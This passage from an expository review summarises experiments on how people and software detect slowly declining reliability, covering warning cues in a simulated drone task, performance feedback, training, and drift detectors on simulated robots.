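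The warning indicated that the instruments disagreed, but not which one was wrong. A student could have worked this out by checking whether the mixture warmed when the colours indicated it should cool. Few seem to have done so, even though a failed round gave them a good reason to. An overseer who learns only that an AI system's error count and its customers' complaints disagree would face the same problem, and might choose whichever source she normally uses.

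### Messages, feedback and practice

A message at the moment of decision can work better than a constant display. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people fly a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each stop they could use the drone's automatic inspection or check the picture themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather, but only 50 percent once a thunderstorm began. Manual checks were right more than 80 percent of the time in both conditions. An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was.

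Some groups also received a cue if they kept choosing the automatic inspection during the storm. The table shows how often people checked by hand.

| Cue | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the constant indicator | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% |

The group with only the constant indicator did not reliably change its behaviour, although it could also see and hear the storm. The written message that the choice might not be a good idea had the largest effect. It also raised sensitivity to potholes during the storm from a d′ of 0.38 to 0.92. The share of correct inspections rose from 60 to 72 percent, but the five groups did not differ significantly on this measure. The analysis covers 116 of the 194 participants because the others did not inspect enough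 stops in time.

The cue requires knowing when the software's reliability has fallen below the person's. In this experiment, the researchers knew because they set the reliability themselves. Silent degradation is a problem because nobody knows it is happening, so a similar message could help people act on a decline only after it had been detected some other way.

Feedback on the system's results comes closer to helping people discover a decline. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, had two groups of ten people identify targets with an automated aid whose reliability changed. One group received feedback on the aid's performance and the other on their own performance. Feedback on the aid helped people update their estimates of its reliability in time, especially when a change was large and lasted long, but it did not affect their trust ratings or performance.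 Reliance also depends on people's confidence in themselves. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) examines this confidence together with trust in automation whose reliability changes.

General advice to be careful seems to do little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people managing uncrewed vehicles could accept or reject automated advice. Some were told to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was inappropriate, but this did not make their decisions about the advice more accurate. A display that revealed more about the automation made them more accurate and faster. Okamura and Yamada's message was hardly more specific than the instruction to check carefully, but their participants could easily inspect the road themselves, whereas people who have to find the flaw in advice need information more than encouragement.

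Practice has had mixed results. In an earlier experiment with the juice factory, Youmans and Ohlsson trained students to work out which of two sets of instruments was faulty. The students improved overall, but they still rarely switched instruments when their usual ones failed. In the urn experiments, people also learned little from experience with switching systems when the signals were noisy. In an eye-tracking study, a short written warning about how to read a climate graph directed people's gaze to the parts that mattered for the long-term trend, but looking at the right part of a graph does not guarantee that a person will recognise a slow change there.

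None of these trials isolates the effect of a fixed baseline or of a fresh reviewer. An insurer could test both cheaply by randomly dividing its reviewers into three groups. One would see the daily counts with last week's average, another would see them with January's average, and the third would be newcomers who saw only samples from January and the present. Each group would also need some records without a drift, to measure its false-alarm rate.

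### Software that watches simulated robots

Software can keep an exact baseline for years and doesn't get tired, so an organisation might prefer to have a program monitor its data. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested how well software detects when a robot's sensors slowly become inaccurate. The study used four simulated walking or running robots. Each had a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. A detector raised an alarm when the predictions became unusually bad.

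Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the robot's velocity readings and increased it by the same amount at every step. He tried 16 rates of growth and three types of detector. The first type flagged a rise in the average prediction error, the second flagged a rise in the error's variability, and the third flagged individual errors that would have been rare before the drift.

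The detectors almost never flagged drift below a threshold rate and almost always flagged drift slightly above it. The table gives this threshold for different settings of the detector that tracked the average prediction error. The last column shows the threshold multiplied by the 700 remaining steps.

| Robot | Threshold (error added per step) | Total error after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.07 to 0.7 |
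| HalfCheetah (two legs, runs) | 0.0003 to 0.004 | 0.21 to 2.8 |
| Walker2d (two legs, walks) | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.21 to 2.1 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.007 to 0.012 | usually fell before then |

Changing the size of the world model hardly affected the thresholds. Hong attributes this to the detector measuring errors relative to their normal scatter. A better model has smaller errors but also less scatter, so the drift has to grow just as much to stand out.

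The threshold depends partly on how long the runs lasted. A drift half as fast would produce the same total error in 1,400 steps, but the runs had ended by then. The detectors compared prediction errors with those from before the drift, a fixed baseline, so at least some of the slower drifts might have set off an alarm in a longer run. The experiment therefore does not show that some drifts are too slow for software ever to detect.

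Hong also tested errors that rose and fell in a regular cycle of 100 steps, and no detector flagged them at any size he tried. He calls such drift fundamentally invisible to this kind of monitoring and argues that the positive and negative errors cancel out. That claim goes further than his evidence, because the two kinds of drift differed greatly in size. A steady drift of 0.01 per step adds up to 7 after 700 steps, but a cycle of size 0.01 never exceeds 0.01. His largest cycle reached only 0.5, and many detectors responded to steady drift only after it had added up to more than that.

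The world model may hide slow cycles from the detectors. It predicts each reading from the previous one, and a slow cycle shifts both by nearly the same amount, so the prediction can remain good while both readings are wrong. The Royal Majesty's position alarm had the same weakness. Checking the robot's velocity with a separate sensor would avoid the problem. Size alone can't explain the result, since the most sensitive settings responded to steady totals below 0.5. Positive and negative errors probably didn't cancel out either, because the detectors used squared prediction errors.

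On Walker2d, the detectors also raised false alarms in 12 to 44 percent of runs with practically no drift, depending on the settings. Hong tried a CUSUM chart as well, which gave a false alarm in more than 95 percent of runs without drift. He concludes that such charts are unsuitable here because the prediction errors do not vary around a constant level. A threshold adjusted for this might have done better, but it would have delayed the alarms.

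The one-legged Hopper robot often fell before any detector responded. With an error growing by 0.05 per step, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detector needed about 50. Hopper was already unstable and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift, so the detector had little time to work. Hong recommends external monitoring for fragile robots.

The experiment involved no people, so it cannot show whether a human watcher would have done better or worse. It does show that software can miss a drift for familiar reasons, such as a poor choice of measure or too little time before the damage is done. A human would not have saved Hopper, because 25 steps last about a fifth of a second in the standard version of the simulation. A robot that can fall that quickly needs a design that tolerates faulty readings, since no alarm would give a person time to act.
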